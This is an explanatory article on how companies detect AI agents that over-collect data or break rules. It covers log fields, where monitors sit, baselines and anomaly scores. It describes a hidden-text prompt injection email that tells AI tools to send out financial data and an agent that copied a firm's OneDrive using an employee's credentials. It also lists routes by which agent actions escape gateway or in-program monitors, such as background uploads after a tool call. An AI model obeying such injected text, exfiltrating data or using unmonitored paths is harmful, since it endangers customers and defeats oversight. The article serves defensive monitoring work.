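# Detecting unusual data aggregation and policy violations by AI agents in companies

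## What are these systems trying to catch?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that pursues a task by calling software tools, with limited or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, check invoices and search internal documents. For this work, an agent needs an account, tools and access to company data. It can then do damage while every step stays within its permissions, by collecting far more information than its task needs or by breaking company rules. Detecting this is a young branch of computer security. It borrows from two older branches, which monitor employees for theft and misuse of data and protect databases against people who piece secrets together from harmless-looking queries.

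Estimates of how many companies run agents differ widely because surveys count different things. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 52% of the financial firms it surveyed were adopting agents in some form, with 29% running pilots and 23% further along. The share is probably lower across the whole economy. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that 34% of finance and insurance businesses used AI of any kind, compared with 20% of all businesses. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found that 18% of businesses with ten or more staff used language models in June 2026, which is roughly the upper limit for the share using agents. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) found that, across industries, agent use in 2025 was below 10% in nearly every business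 function. Large companies have since moved faster. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), based on a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, reports that 40% of respondents from firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

### A support agent and 40,000 records

Suppose an online retailer uses an agent for customer support. A customer writes that her parcel has not arrived. The agent looks up her record, checks the carrier's tracking service and emails a reply. Each request the agent makes to another program (here the customer database, the tracking service and the email system) is a tool call. The whole run, from her message to the reply, is a session. The session's trajectory is the ordered record of what the agent received and did: her message, the retailer's standing instructions, every tool call with the data it returned,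 and the reply.

A retailer cannot predict which customer will write next, so it lets its AI customer service agent read any customer record. The agent normally needs one record per session. In one session that begins with a question about a late parcel, it reads 40,000. The database allows every request because the agent's account has permission to read every record.

In this example the agent has its own account. Other agents work with delegated access, using a person's permissions. If a support employee starts the agent under her own login, the database log records its 40,000 reads under her name. TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* reports a conference talk in which Rob Juncker, chief product officer of the security vendor Mimecast, described a case of delegated access. An employee gave a research agent his credentials, and the agent copied the organisation's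 entire OneDrive, Microsoft's online file store, to a cloud storage account. It kept running after the employee left because nobody had disabled his login. Juncker did not name the organisation, and his firm sells protection against such events, so his account illustrates what can happen with delegated access but doesn't establish how common it is.

### Unusual, too much, or against the rules

Three separate things may be wrong with the 40,000 reads. They are abnormal access, meaning access unlike the agent's past. They are also aggregation, which means gathering items that are more sensitive together than individually. One customer's address is not very sensitive, but a competitor or a fraudster would pay for the complete customer list. If the retailer has a rule that the agent may open only the record of the customer it is serving, the session is also a policy violation, an action that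 breaks a rule of the organisation whether or not the agent's permissions allow it. These problems coincide in this session, but in less extreme sessions one can occur without the others.

When the retailer opens a shop in Japan, its agent spends the first morning calling a translation tool it has never used, at hours when it used to be idle, for customers in a country it has never served. Each session still touches one record and follows every rule. A detector that compares the present with the past will flag the whole morning even though nothing is wrong. Simon Hunt, chief product officer of the security vendor Securonix, lists a legitimate change in how a company uses its agent as one of the ordinary explanations for a deviation, along with misuse, compromise and settings that have drifted.

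Aggregation can occur without any deviation. The retailer lets customers pause their deliveries while they are away. Every evening since its first week, the agent has compiled a report for the warehouse listing the paused deliveries, the addresses and the value of each customer's recent orders. No rule forbids the report, and it is the most regular thing the agent does. Yet anyone who reads it can tell which buyers of expensive jewellery probably have empty homes this week. No single record contains that fact. Working out a protected fact from items that do not state it is called inference, and it is one reason aggregation matters even when each item looks trivial.

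In a pure policy violation, an agent breaks a rule without behaving unusually or aggregating data. For example, a company may require its agent to confirm a customer's identity before giving out a delivery address, but a mistake in the agent's instructions may cause it to skip this check in every session from launch. Comparing a session with earlier ones would not reveal the violation, because they all contain it. Each session also involves only one record and one address, so there is no aggregation to detect. Finding the violation requires checking the session against the rule.

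These differences affect how seriously to take an alarm. Unusual behaviour may indicate a problem, but often there is none. A policy violation is a fault by the organisation's own standard, even if the rule is a bad one. Aggregation is harder to judge than either, because 40,000 records may be far too many or exactly as many as needed, depending on the task and who receives the result. A company that relies only on a detector for unusual access will keep sending out the warehouse report and the unchecked addresses.

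### How the agent got there

The 40,000 reads could have happened without anyone intending harm. The customer asked why her parcel was late, and instead of checking her order, the agent may have paged through the database to see whether other customers had the same problem. In that case, the agent exceeded or misread its task. Juncker's talk described a company that gave marketing agents all its customer data, sales records and internal messages, with no human oversight. The agents emailed customer data to the wrong clients and copied competitors in on messages.

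A person may also direct the agent to do harm. For example, a support employee who is about to join a competitor asks it to collect all customers' contact details "for a satisfaction survey". The agent carries out the request correctly, and only the employee's purpose is wrong.

An outsider may also have taken over the agent, through either hostile text or a stolen credential. In an attack with hostile text, called prompt injection, the attacker places an instruction inside material that the agent will read as part of its work, and the agent follows it. According to Juncker, Mimecast itself received an email containing white text on a white background, invisible to a human reader, that instructed any AI tool processing the message to search the inbox for financial information and intellectual property and send them to an outside address. A thief who steals the agent's access token, the digital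 key that identifies it to the database, can send requests under the agent's name without involving the language model.

In each of these versions, the database log shows the same agent account, time, and 40,000 record numbers. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security firm AttackIQ says that an attacker working through an agent may not behave very differently from a company's own agent pushing against its limits. He advises looking at what happened before and after the access. The trajectory helps with that, but it doesn't always reveal the cause. It might open with the message "Please check every account affected by the billing error." This could be a worried customer's clumsy request, which the agent took too literally. A dishonest employee, or an attacker posing as a customer, could also type the same words as a pretext.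 The cause depends on who wrote the message and why, which the company's systems may not record.

An investigator can briefly put off finding the cause, because ending the agent's session stops the reading in most cases. But if a thief holds the access token, the company must also revoke it, and if an employee gave the order, she can still try again by hand with her own login. The lasting fix also depends on the cause: clearer instructions if the agent overreached, a disciplinary inquiry if an employee gave the order, and a search for the point of entry if there was an attack.

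Employees who cause data losses fall into much the same groups. TechTarget cites a report by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, that attributed 53% of insider incidents to negligence or error, 20% to people whom an outsider had compromised or manipulated, and 27% to malice. There is no reason to expect the same proportions among AI agents. They don't hold grudges or leave to join a competitor, but they will read a hostile email as readily as a genuine one, which gives outsiders a way to manipulate them.

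### Why permissions do not settle the matter

A permission allows an account to take a type of action, such as reading customer records. It does not cover whether a particular read suits the task. Suppose one of the retailer's kettles turns out to be a fire hazard, and a manager asks the agent to find and warn everyone who bought one. That session also reads 40,000 records through the same account and tool calls, but this time the company wants the agent to read them.

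Narrower permissions do help. Ali Sarrafi, chief executive of the vendor Kovant, warns in Help Net Security's *More employees get AI tools, fewer rely on them at work* (2026) of "permitted access being misused outside its intended workflow". His example is an agent that is allowed to query data on all users' preferences but should see only one person's while booking a trip. He wants permissions that adjust to the scope of each task. On the support desk, each session could then read only the record of the customer who wrote in, and the runaway session would have failed when it tried to read a second record. Brian Golumbeck of the security firm Optiv is stricter, saying in the IT Brew article that if an agent tries to act outside its scope, the company should kill it or ask for a decision on whether to permit the step.

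Companies mostly cannot define the full scope of every task, so detection has to do more than enforce a defined scope. In ordinary support work, an agent may need to open several customers' records to identify a J. Smith who wrote from a new email address, or follow a complaint about a double charge to a spouse's account. A scope broad enough to allow this also lets the agent open records it doesn't need, while a narrow one blocks legitimate work. Limits on reading also don't prevent the agent from misusing a record it had good reason to open, such as by giving out the customer's address without an identity check.

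### What carries over from watching staff

Long before companies used AI agents, they had to deal with employees who used permitted access for unapproved purposes. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) notes that malicious insiders are few and evasive. On a network, they show up as lost, stolen or destroyed data, so investigators search for them in centrally collected system logs. The usual commercial tool is user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), which records a person's logins, application use, data retrieval volume and administrative changes across several systems over a long period. It builds a baseline, a statistical description of past behaviour, and alerts an analyst when new activity departs from it.

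The method works on people because they have regular habits. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, written by a security executive at the vendor Exabeam, lists the ones the method relies on: predictable hours, a steady set of applications, familiar locations, and activities that fit the role. Several of these are not useful signals when the user is an agent. A 3 a.m. login is a warning sign for an office worker but normal for a program that runs around the clock. Location is also unreliable, since an agent runs on servers and the company or its cloud provider may move it between data centres to save money.

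Speed and volume can also mislead. An agent may legitimately contact dozens of services within seconds, so a limit set for people would raise constant false alarms. But that speed also removes a protection companies seldom recognized, which is the time a person needs to collect data. An employee opening 40,000 records by hand, at one a minute, would need 83 eight-hour working days, giving a colleague or an auditor ample time to notice. An agent opening ten a second would finish in a little over an hour. Hunt adds that agents explore the limits of their access rights much faster than a person could, with no sense of what is appropriate and no loyalty to the company.

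An agent can still be compared with its own history and its own job. A finance agent normally reads the accounts, but if it opens personnel files, that is worth checking at any hour. Hunt and the Exabeam author both recommend baselines of the data, tools and systems that an agent normally uses. Both work for companies that sell behavioural analytics, and neither offers measurements of how well it works on agents. Delegated access further complicates the comparison because the employee and the agent share one login. The agent's work at night can then be mistaken for the employee's, or make the employee's own activity look suspicious.

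An agent is easier to monitor than an employee in one respect. An analyst can't see an employee's reasons, but an agent's instructions, the text it reads and every call it makes exist as data while the session runs. If the retailer keeps that data, an analyst can see that the kettle session began with a manager's request for a recall and the other session with a question about one late parcel.

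## What must be recorded before anything can be detected?

A company must decide what its agents' logs will record before it knows which questions it will ask of them, because nobody can add a missing field after a session ends. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe three possible results when an auditor checks a session against a company rule: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the log lacks a fact needed to tell. They give a simple proof that a rule becomes uncheckable if a single field it depends on is missing from every relevant entry, however many events the log holds.

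### The fields of a useful entry

In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) of the log analysis vendor Splunk list seven fields that every log entry needs: the time, an entry number, the task the agent is working on, the person who gave the task, the agent, the tool, and the type of action (such as read, write or share). They treat the record touched and its sensitivity label as optional, and they leave out the text of prompts and the data that tools return. Nian and colleagues ask for more detail, and if a log shows that an agent queried a database but not what it asked for or what came back, they count the action as recorded but impossible to reconstruct.

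An entry that meets both standards might look like this for the retailer's runaway session. The values are invented, and in this version a support employee started the agent under her own login.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 5 October 2026, 14:02:11 UTC |
| Entry number | 7730412 |
| Person | Support employee 2217 |
| Agent | Support agent, copy 9 |
| Session | 58213 |
| Tool | Customer database |
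| Type of action | Search |
| Arguments | All customers with a delayed parcel, page 1 |
| Data returned | 500 records, with their customer numbers |
| Sensitivity label | Confidential |
| Parent task | Ticket 90417: late parcel, customer 3318 |

At 500 records a page, the session leaves 80 such entries. Without the "data returned" field, an analyst would see 80 searches but could not tell whether they returned 40,000 records or none, as repeated searches for a misspelled surname might. If the data later turned up for sale, the retailer would not know which customers to warn.

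If the log left out the parent task, the analyst would know that the agent read 40,000 records but not why. Reading them for the kettle recall would look the same as reading them for the late parcel. The analyst also couldn't check the rule that the agent may open only the record of the customer it is serving, because the log wouldn't show which customer that was.

The sensitivity label is the company's grade for its data, such as public, internal or confidential. It lets an analyst find a worrying session without opening the data. Mishra and Sharad give the example of an agent asked to summarise a quarter's sales. The agent reads the sales spreadsheet, searches the customer system, opens a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a large Slack channel. An analyst can spot the last two steps from the labels and action types alone, provided someone has already labelled the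 pay table.

The log also needs to record refusals, retries and approvals, not just successful calls, and link them together. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a human's approval on the second attempt. If the log holds only the sent email, an auditor can't tell a clean run from a retry that got around the check. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, counts a method as covering a whole run only if it links the separate events to that run.

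The log must also be hard to alter, particularly if the agent can write to where the log is stored. Nian and colleagues rank four levels of protection, from weakest to strongest: none, logs that allow additions but no deletions, entries chained together by cryptographic fingerprints, and entries with digital signatures, which an outsider can verify. The added delay seems small. They report that Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and signs the record, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. A language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond.

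### Whose name is in the log

When an agent acts through an employee's delegated access, the agent field is most likely to be missing, because the database log shows only the employee's name. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that systems often log an agent's calls on a user's behalf the same way as the user's own calls. An investigator who finds 40,000 reads under employee 2217 may have to ask her whether she made them, with little evidence to check her answer against.

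Records from the employee's computer may not show whether the employee or an agent acted. The *i³ Threat Advisory* from DTEX, which sells insider-threat software, examined an agent that operates a computer by simulating mouse clicks and keystrokes. Its activity looked the same as a user's, including the program that appeared to have launched it. The remaining clue was that the agent's process started a second process in Python, which an analyst would have to know to look for.

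The remedy is a credential that identifies both the agent and the person who authorised it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* points to a standard type of access token that can name the agent in a separate "actor" entry. The system that checks the token can then log both identities. Where several agents work together, *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents, calls for a more detailed record: who requested the action, which agent planned it, which one carried it out, and under whose authority.

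Few companies seem to have reached this point. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the vendor Strata in which 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The paper's conclusion that accountability is absent in about three-quarters of deployments is too strong, because a company that can trace every action in its cloud systems but not on its laptops would be counted in the other 72%.

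Even with both names, an analyst may not know which task an action belonged to. Mishra and Sharad describe an agent that, within a short time and for the same user, reads a document, searches a Slack channel, reads a second document, posts a draft summary to the channel and writes a report. These could be five steps of one task, two tasks (one in the document store and one in Slack), or five separate tasks. Mishra and Sharad prove that no one can tell which from ordinary logs, because every way of dividing the actions into tasks fits the same log if no field records which task each action served.

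A session number doesn't fully solve this, because an agent may start helper agents, each with its own session, and may need several sessions to finish a task after failed attempts. Mishra and Sharad therefore give each task its own identifier and record which task led to which. The gateway, a program between the agent and its tools, issues the identifier, because an agent that could write its own might record its actions under somebody else's task.

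They tested the alternatives on simulated activity by 100,000 agents. One method groups events by trace, a label that software attaches to a chain of connected requests. It recovered a median of only 6% of a task's events when agents read from several tools in parallel, and 4% when agents retried failed steps. Grouping events that happened close together in time typically recovered all of them, as did a combination of the two methods that resembles what security teams do today, but both could also include events from other tasks running at the same time. Their own method scored perfectly, but the simulation had given it the correct task for every event that passed through the gateway. The extra fields added 247 bytes to each entry and less than a third of a millisecond to 95% of calls in a small trial.

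The person's identity is still useful when the task is known. A dishonest employee could split a theft into ten tasks that each read one confidential document and an eleventh that sends them out. No single task would look large, but an analyst could add up everything the agents did for that employee.

### Four places to take the record

A company can record an agent's actions inside the agent program, at a gateway, at the data source or in the operating system. The agent program can record the most detail, including the instructions, the tool's name, the arguments and the earlier steps of the session. However, a faulty or compromised program may keep an unreliable log, and the program records nothing when a thief uses a stolen access token without running it.

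A gateway is a separate program, so its log doesn't rely on the agent to report its own actions accurately. It can record the content of each request that passes through it, but nothing about requests that take another route. The data source, such as the customer database, can log every read it answers, including reads made to steal data. That log contains the login and the query, but not the task behind the query or where the data went next. The operating system can record which programs opened which files and network connections on a machine. Its log doesn't show which tool call or session they belonged to, and it mixes the agent's activity with that of unrelated programs.

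### How much guardscope found unchecked

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, measured how much these choices matter. They studied controls, which are programs that check an agent's actions as they happen, and examined which actions each control had a chance to check. This matters for logging too, because a control can't record an action that never reaches it.

They listed 15 paths from a language model's decision to an effect in the world, then defined eight designs for a control. One design has no control. Three use a gateway: the first handles tool calls sent over HTTP, the protocol of the web; the second also blocks all other outgoing connections; and the third additionally handles calls to tools on the same machine. Another three work inside the agent program: one uses the program's own permission system, one combines that system with a gateway, and one uses a policy engine,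 which checks each call against written rules. The last design works in the kernel, the core of the operating system, through which programs open files and connections.

The table shows which paths each group of designs should in theory cover. "Depends" means the result varies with how the company has set up its systems.

| Path | Gateway | Inside the agent program | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that works only in the agent program's memory | No | Yes | No |
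| File or network operation by the agent program itself | No | No | Yes |
| Separate program that starts and ends within a call | No | Yes | Yes |
| Direct connection to the internet | Blocked in two designs | No | Yes |
| Connection through a helper program on the same machine | No | No | Yes |
| Tool call over HTTP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool call to a local program through its input and output | One design | Yes | Yes |
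| Tool call through another local channel | One design | Yes | Yes |
| Tool call made from within another tool | Depends | No | Yes |
| Work passed to another agent | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Job left with a scheduler to run later | No | No | Depends |
| Background program that outlives the call | No | No | Yes |
| Model output carried out without a tool call | Depends | No | Yes |
| Request to a tool server that is not a tool call | Depends | No | Yes |
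| Request from a tool server back to the agent program | No | No | Yes |

The plain gateway covers one of the 15 paths, the designs inside the agent program cover five, and the kernel covers 13. Every design outside the kernel misses the same five paths, so combining a gateway with a permission system doesn't cover them. For example, an agent could save customer records to a file and start a background program that uploads them after the tool call has ended. The gateway's log might then contain a few ordinary reads and no upload.

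To test the table, Toyoda and colleagues built all eight designs with real products, including Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as a gateway and ActPlane as the kernel control. They fed the same 15 actions into a real agent program each time, without a language model, so that every run was identical. Before each run, the control had to refuse a forbidden action to show that it was working. A separate sensor called Tracee recorded what happened in the kernel. They compared Tracee's record with the control's own to tell whether the control had checked an action, the action had bypassed it, or something else, such as a network block, had stopped the action. When a control recorded a refusal, they checked the kernel record to confirm that the action hadn't happened.

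The plain gateway checked only the tool calls over HTTP. The permission system and gateway together checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs, opening network connections and reading credentials. ActPlane checked seven of the 15 actions, far fewer than one would expect from the table. It missed all seven tool calls because it had not been set up to intercept them, and it missed one network message sent by a method it doesn't cover. The 13 paths are therefore the most a kernel control could cover, and an actual product may cover far fewer. Based on these results, the permission system and ActPlane together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues did not run that combination.

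The measurements support only part of the table, because the 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths. The remaining rows rest on reasoning about the designs. Toyoda and colleagues drew up the list of paths in discussion with two language models, so it may be incomplete. They measured whether a control checked an action, not whether it judged the action correctly.

None of the study's eight designs uses the data source's own log, an important place to look for bulk reading of company data. A database that logs its reads will log all 40,000, whichever path the requests took. To detect excessive reading, a company needs both this log, which can show how much an agent's login read, and the log inside the agent program, which can show why. The two logs need a shared task or session number to connect them.

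### Agents that a monitor never receives

A monitoring service also covers only the agents whose logs reach it in the right form. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* lists the requirements for a service that searches agents' logs for suspicious sessions. The agent must run on Google's Agent Runtime, be built with version 1.2 or later of Google's Agent Development Kit for Python, and have already produced some data. The company must keep the logs and traces in the same US region, leave tracing on, store the full text of prompts and responses, and give Google's scanner permission to read them. It must also apply for access to the service, and someone must then enable the analysis for that agent.

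These conditions exclude any agent that runs on a Google competitor's cloud or the company's own servers, and any that keeps its logs in Europe. They also exclude an agent on Google's platform if its developers turned off tracing or chose not to store prompts. Google Cloud doesn't say how many agents this excludes, but it could easily be most of them at a company with agents from several suppliers.

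Agents that fail the conditions don't appear in the service's list at all, so a security team could turn on monitoring for every agent listed and wrongly believe it had covered them all. The team therefore needs its own inventory to compare with the list. Mishra and Sharad recommend a similar comparison for tools. If a tool in the inventory produces no log entries while an agent is working, the agent may not have used it, or its calls may have taken another route. If the company forces all calls through the gateway, a call that bypasses it can itself trigger an alert.

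### The log as a second copy of the data

Storing prompts and responses, as Google requires, can expose the data an agent reads. If an agent reads 40,000 customer records and the log keeps everything the database returned, the log becomes a second copy of those records. Security analysts and outside suppliers may have access to the log, including some who could never open the database. The two obvious remedies are redaction, which removes names and other identifying details from a full log, and metadata-only logging, which records facts about each call but none of its content.

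Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these remedies in *Where the Evidence Lives*, using 240 runs of automated data processing with invented customers. In 210 runs they planted a fault, such as selecting the wrong customer's records. They prepared each log in 15 versions and gave every version to a program that tried to find and repair the fault. A second program tried to work out which of 32 candidates the run concerned. The table shows six of the versions. Repairs are counted out of 190 because 20 of the faults left the output correct.

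| Version of the log | Wrong outputs repaired (of 190) | Runs that exposed the customer's identity (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | 190 | 240 |
| Redaction by text pattern | 120 | 163 |
| Redaction by field | 120 | 226 |
| Metadata only | 95 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 190 | 0 |
| Pseudonyms that change with each run | 190 | 0 |

Redaction did badly on both counts. Pattern redaction removes text that looks like an email address or phone number, and field redaction deletes named fields such as a record's owner. With either method, the repair program could no longer determine whether the records belonged to the customer in the request. Identifying details also survived in places the redaction didn't reach, such as an encoded email address in a notification. After pattern redaction, the second program could still identify the right customer in 225 of the 240 runs.

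Logging only metadata exposed nobody in this test, but the repair program then missed all 60 faults that involved another customer's data. The retailer needs evidence of such faults to enforce its rule that the agent may open only the current customer's record. Metadata can show that the agent opened one record, as expected, but not that it opened the wrong one.

The last two versions in the table avoid this trade-off by allowing the comparison without naming the customer. A comparison fact is an answer that a trusted program works out from the full data and writes into the log, such as that none of the records belong to the requested customer. A pseudonym is a code that replaces a customer's identity, so that readers of the log can make the comparison themselves. Comparison facts work only for questions that someone thought of in advance. Xu and colleagues tested a second, independently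 written repair program on 42 faults, and it succeeded on all 42 with pseudonyms but on 39 with comparison facts.

Pseudonyms that change with each session make aggregation harder to detect. An analyst who sees 1,000 sessions that each read one record can't tell whether the agent has looked up 1,000 customers or the same customer 1,000 times. Pseudonyms that stay the same would show the difference, but they would also let anyone with the log follow a customer from session to session.

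Row counts cause a similar conflict. An attacker who already knew how many rows each customer had could identify the customer in 97 of the 240 runs under each of the 15 versions, including metadata-only. Removing certain counts from the version with comparison facts stopped this attack without losing any of the original program's repairs. But detecting bulk reading requires knowing how many records an agent read. Logging a range, such as "more than 1,000", might block the attack and still reveal bulk reading, though Xu and colleagues didn't test that.

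Their results come from invented data and concern repairing faults, not detecting misuse. They also wrote the pseudonym program for the same identifier formats that the attacking program searched for. Real support emails, in which customers mention neighbours, illnesses and holiday dates in their own words, would probably be harder to clean.

### The legal duty to keep logs

The EU AI Act will require some companies to keep their agents' logs. The rule, published on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, applies to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, when the system is high-risk. They must keep the system's automatically generated logs, as far as they control them, for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Other European or national law, particularly data protection law, can override this. Banks and other financial institutions keep the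 logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

This duty doesn't apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including recruitment, managing workers and assessing creditworthiness. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the new dates apply to both deployers and the providers who supply the systems. A system in use before the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

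Article 26 would normally cover an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not the retailer's support agent. It sets how long a deployer must keep the logs but doesn't list the fields they must contain. A company could keep its logs for the full six months and still be unable to tell whether an employee or her agent had read the records.

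## How does a detector learn what is normal for an agent?

Once a company has logged what its agents do, it can compare each new session with earlier ones. It chooses features to measure, collects their past values as a baseline, scores how far each new session departs from that baseline, and alerts an analyst when the score exceeds a set threshold.

### From a log to an alert

Suppose the online retailer has a second agent that investigates suspicious orders by looking up other customers who share the delivery address or payment card. A detector monitors this agent through features, which are numbers or categories that a program computes from the log, such as how many customer records the agent read, how many of them were confidential, or whether it used a tool for the first time. The detector can only find problems that change its features. If it only counts records, it will miss a session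 in which the agent reads its usual number of records but takes them from the payroll table.

The retailer must also choose a period over which to count records. If the fraud agent reads 12 records in each of 500 sessions a day, its daily total is 6,000. A session that reads 40 adds 28 to that total, less than 0.5%, which nobody would notice. Counting by session would reveal it, but would miss a theft spread across the day's sessions. Three extra records per session would look ordinary in each session but raise the daily total by a quarter. The retailer can keep both counts.

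Next, it collects several weeks of history. A live agent's history may include misuse that nobody has noticed, although the usual assumption, stated in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026), is that the company has a set of harmless sessions to learn from. Any misuse in the history becomes part of the baseline, as would happen with the support agent that had skipped the identity check since launch. Someone should therefore check a sample of the history against the company's rules before the detector uses it.

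Suppose the history shows an average of 12 records a session with a standard deviation of 4. The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. If half the sessions read 8 records and half read 16, for example, the average is 12 and the standard deviation is 4. A new session then reads 40 records. Its z-score is the distance from the average, measured in standard deviations:

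z = (40 − 12) / 4 = 7

With a threshold of 3, the retailer would receive an alert for any session that reads 24 records or more. A lower threshold would catch smaller thefts but also flag more sessions that are harmless.

Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis*, a guide for companies that keep customer records in Salesforce's software, applies this method to the accounts of people and AI agents. Its example is a fictitious employee who plans to take data to her next employer. Her account processes an average of 99 rows of data a day, with a standard deviation of 36.44. One day it processes 4,151, giving a z-score of 111. Three other detectors raise alerts because she switched from lists of her own contacts to lists of everyone's, made 11 requests in 58 seconds, and opened a type of record she had never used. The guide suggests combining these findings in a weighted sum so that an analyst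 receives one alert instead of four.

The guide's sample code can miss a sudden jump in an agent's activity if its past behaviour never varied. A z-score is calculated by dividing by the standard deviation, and the code sets the score to zero when the standard deviation is zero. An agent that had read exactly one record every day would therefore score zero on the day it read 40,000. This matters more for agents than for people, because few employees are that regular but an agent with a narrow job may be. The other three detectors might still catch the jump, and a simple fix is to set a minimum standard deviation, such as one record.

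### Counts with long tails

A z-score of 7 doesn't prove that something is wrong, because counts of records rarely follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. If the fraud agent's counts did follow it, a session would score that high about once in 800 billion. But the counts have a long tail. They can't fall below zero, but they can rise very high, because most cases are simple while a few involve large fraud rings.

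Suppose instead that the logarithms of the counts follow a bell curve, which gives the counts a moderately long tail. With the same average of 12 and standard deviation of 4, about one session in 18,000 would read 40 or more records. At 500 sessions a day, that would cause a false alert roughly every five weeks. A count of 40 still has a z-score of 7, but that score is much weaker evidence that something is wrong.

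Long tails can also hide misuse, because one extreme session inflates the standard deviation. For example, if 999 sessions of the retailer's support agent read one record each and the kettle recall session read 40,000, the average is 41 records and the standard deviation is 1,264. The table shows how three methods would classify a new session. The first two use a threshold of 3. The third flags any session above the 99th percentile, the value that 99% of past sessions did not exceed. Here, that value is one record.

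| Records read in the new session | Ordinary z-score | z-score of the logarithm | Above the 99th percentile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 3,000 | 2.3 | 23.9 | Yes |
| 40,000 | 31.6 | 31.6 | Yes |

The ordinary z-score misses a theft of 3,000 records because of one legitimate recall. Taking logarithms of the counts first turns equal ratios into equal distances, so going from 1 record to 10 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. This reduces the recall's influence on the baseline, so the theft stands out. Since zero has no logarithm, detectors that use this method usually add one to every count.

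Percentiles, also called quantiles, depend only on the order of the values, so the recall would have the same effect on the threshold whether it read 400 records or 40,000. But they don't measure how far a session is above the threshold. The retailer would get the same alert for a session that read two records, perhaps for a customer and her spouse, as for one that read the whole database. Setting a minimum for alerts, such as 20 records, would help. Percentiles also need a long history, because 200 sessions are too few to estimate what happens once in 1,000. And if behaviour doesn't change, a threshold at the 99th percentile will flag up to 1% of sessions even if the agent does nothing wrong.

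Some peaks recur on a schedule. Salesforce expects more activity at the end of each quarter and less at weekends, and it suggests forecasting each account's activity with a model that learns such cycles, such as its own Moirai. The detector then compares each new value with the forecast for that day instead of a general average. But a model can only learn a cycle that appears in its data, and the guide's method searches at most 180 days of logs. A retailer that launched its agent in March would also have no data from an earlier Christmas to compare with December.

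### How Salesforce watches 12,000 agents

Salesforce has built a larger system of this kind for Agentforce, its platform for customers to create their own agents. Rittinghouse and Huang presented it in March 2026 at [un]prompted, an AI security conference, in a talk titled *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*. Handelman, in *[un]prompted 2026*, lists both speakers as security data scientists at Salesforce and links to the recording. Most of the detail here comes from third-party notes on the transcript, also titled *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*. The notes mistakenly give Huang's surname as Rittinghouse, so they may contain other small errors.

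The system covers about 1.8 million prompts a day, from more than 12,000 active agents in 55,000 customer organisations, and produces fewer than 30 alerts a day for analysts to investigate. Each customer designs its own agents, so Salesforce can't write one description of correct behaviour for all of them. It also can't inspect the prompts, because they are its customers' data. The detector therefore works from records of what the agents did, such as the tools they called and the data they read.

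The detector keeps separate baselines for the user, the agent and the organisation, and combines the departures from all three. Suppose an employee at the retailer moves to a new team and asks the support agent for twice as many records as before. Her requests would be far from her own baseline but might not be far from the agent's, because other members of the team already use it that way. According to the notes, baselines for agents produce far fewer false alarms than baselines for users, because an agent's design restricts what it does more than a job restricts a person. The notes don't include figures for the difference.

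Requiring several departures at once reduces false alarms most when the departures are independent. If each of the three baselines independently flagged 1% of harmless sessions, all three would flag only one harmless session in a million. But real departures often share a cause. A big sale could raise the number of records read by the employee, the agent and the whole retailer on the same day. Requiring several departures could also hide some misuse. If a dishonest employee uses a busy agent for searches that are normal for the agent, only her own baseline will show a departure.

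Some of the features measure breadth through how often the agent queries the database in a session and what share of the available data it reads. These help distinguish looking up one customer from copying the customer list. Others measure sensitivity, such as how rarely agents read a particular field, whether Salesforce has marked it as personal data, and whether this agent has opened it before. The fraud agent could read its usual 12 records and still cause an alert by opening the date of birth field for the first time.

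Rittinghouse and Huang's team also tried a feature that measured the complexity of each database query, on the theory that a thief would need complex queries to extract data. They abandoned it because the agents write the queries themselves, so complexity mostly reflected how a customer had designed its agent, not what the user wanted. Counts of tool calls and of reads of sensitive data worked better and took much less effort to build. The team also began using one table of log data for each calculation instead of combining several, which cut the model's retraining time by two-thirds.

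The first version of the logs recorded what had happened but not which user or agent had done it, so the security team had to ask Salesforce's engineers to add both identities.

A new agent has no history, so Salesforce expects unreliable alerts for its first 14 days and advises warning analysts beforehand so that they don't lose trust in the system. This gap comes at a risky time, when mistakes in the agent's instructions are new and nobody has used it much. The organisation's baseline and the user's can partly fill the gap, since both may exist before the agent does. The new agent can also be compared with others that do the same job. In *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep*, a post for the vendor Splunk, Sharad recommends checking whether an agent has drifted from its role or its peers. Peer comparison requires existing agents in the same job, so it would not work for the retailer's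 first support agent.

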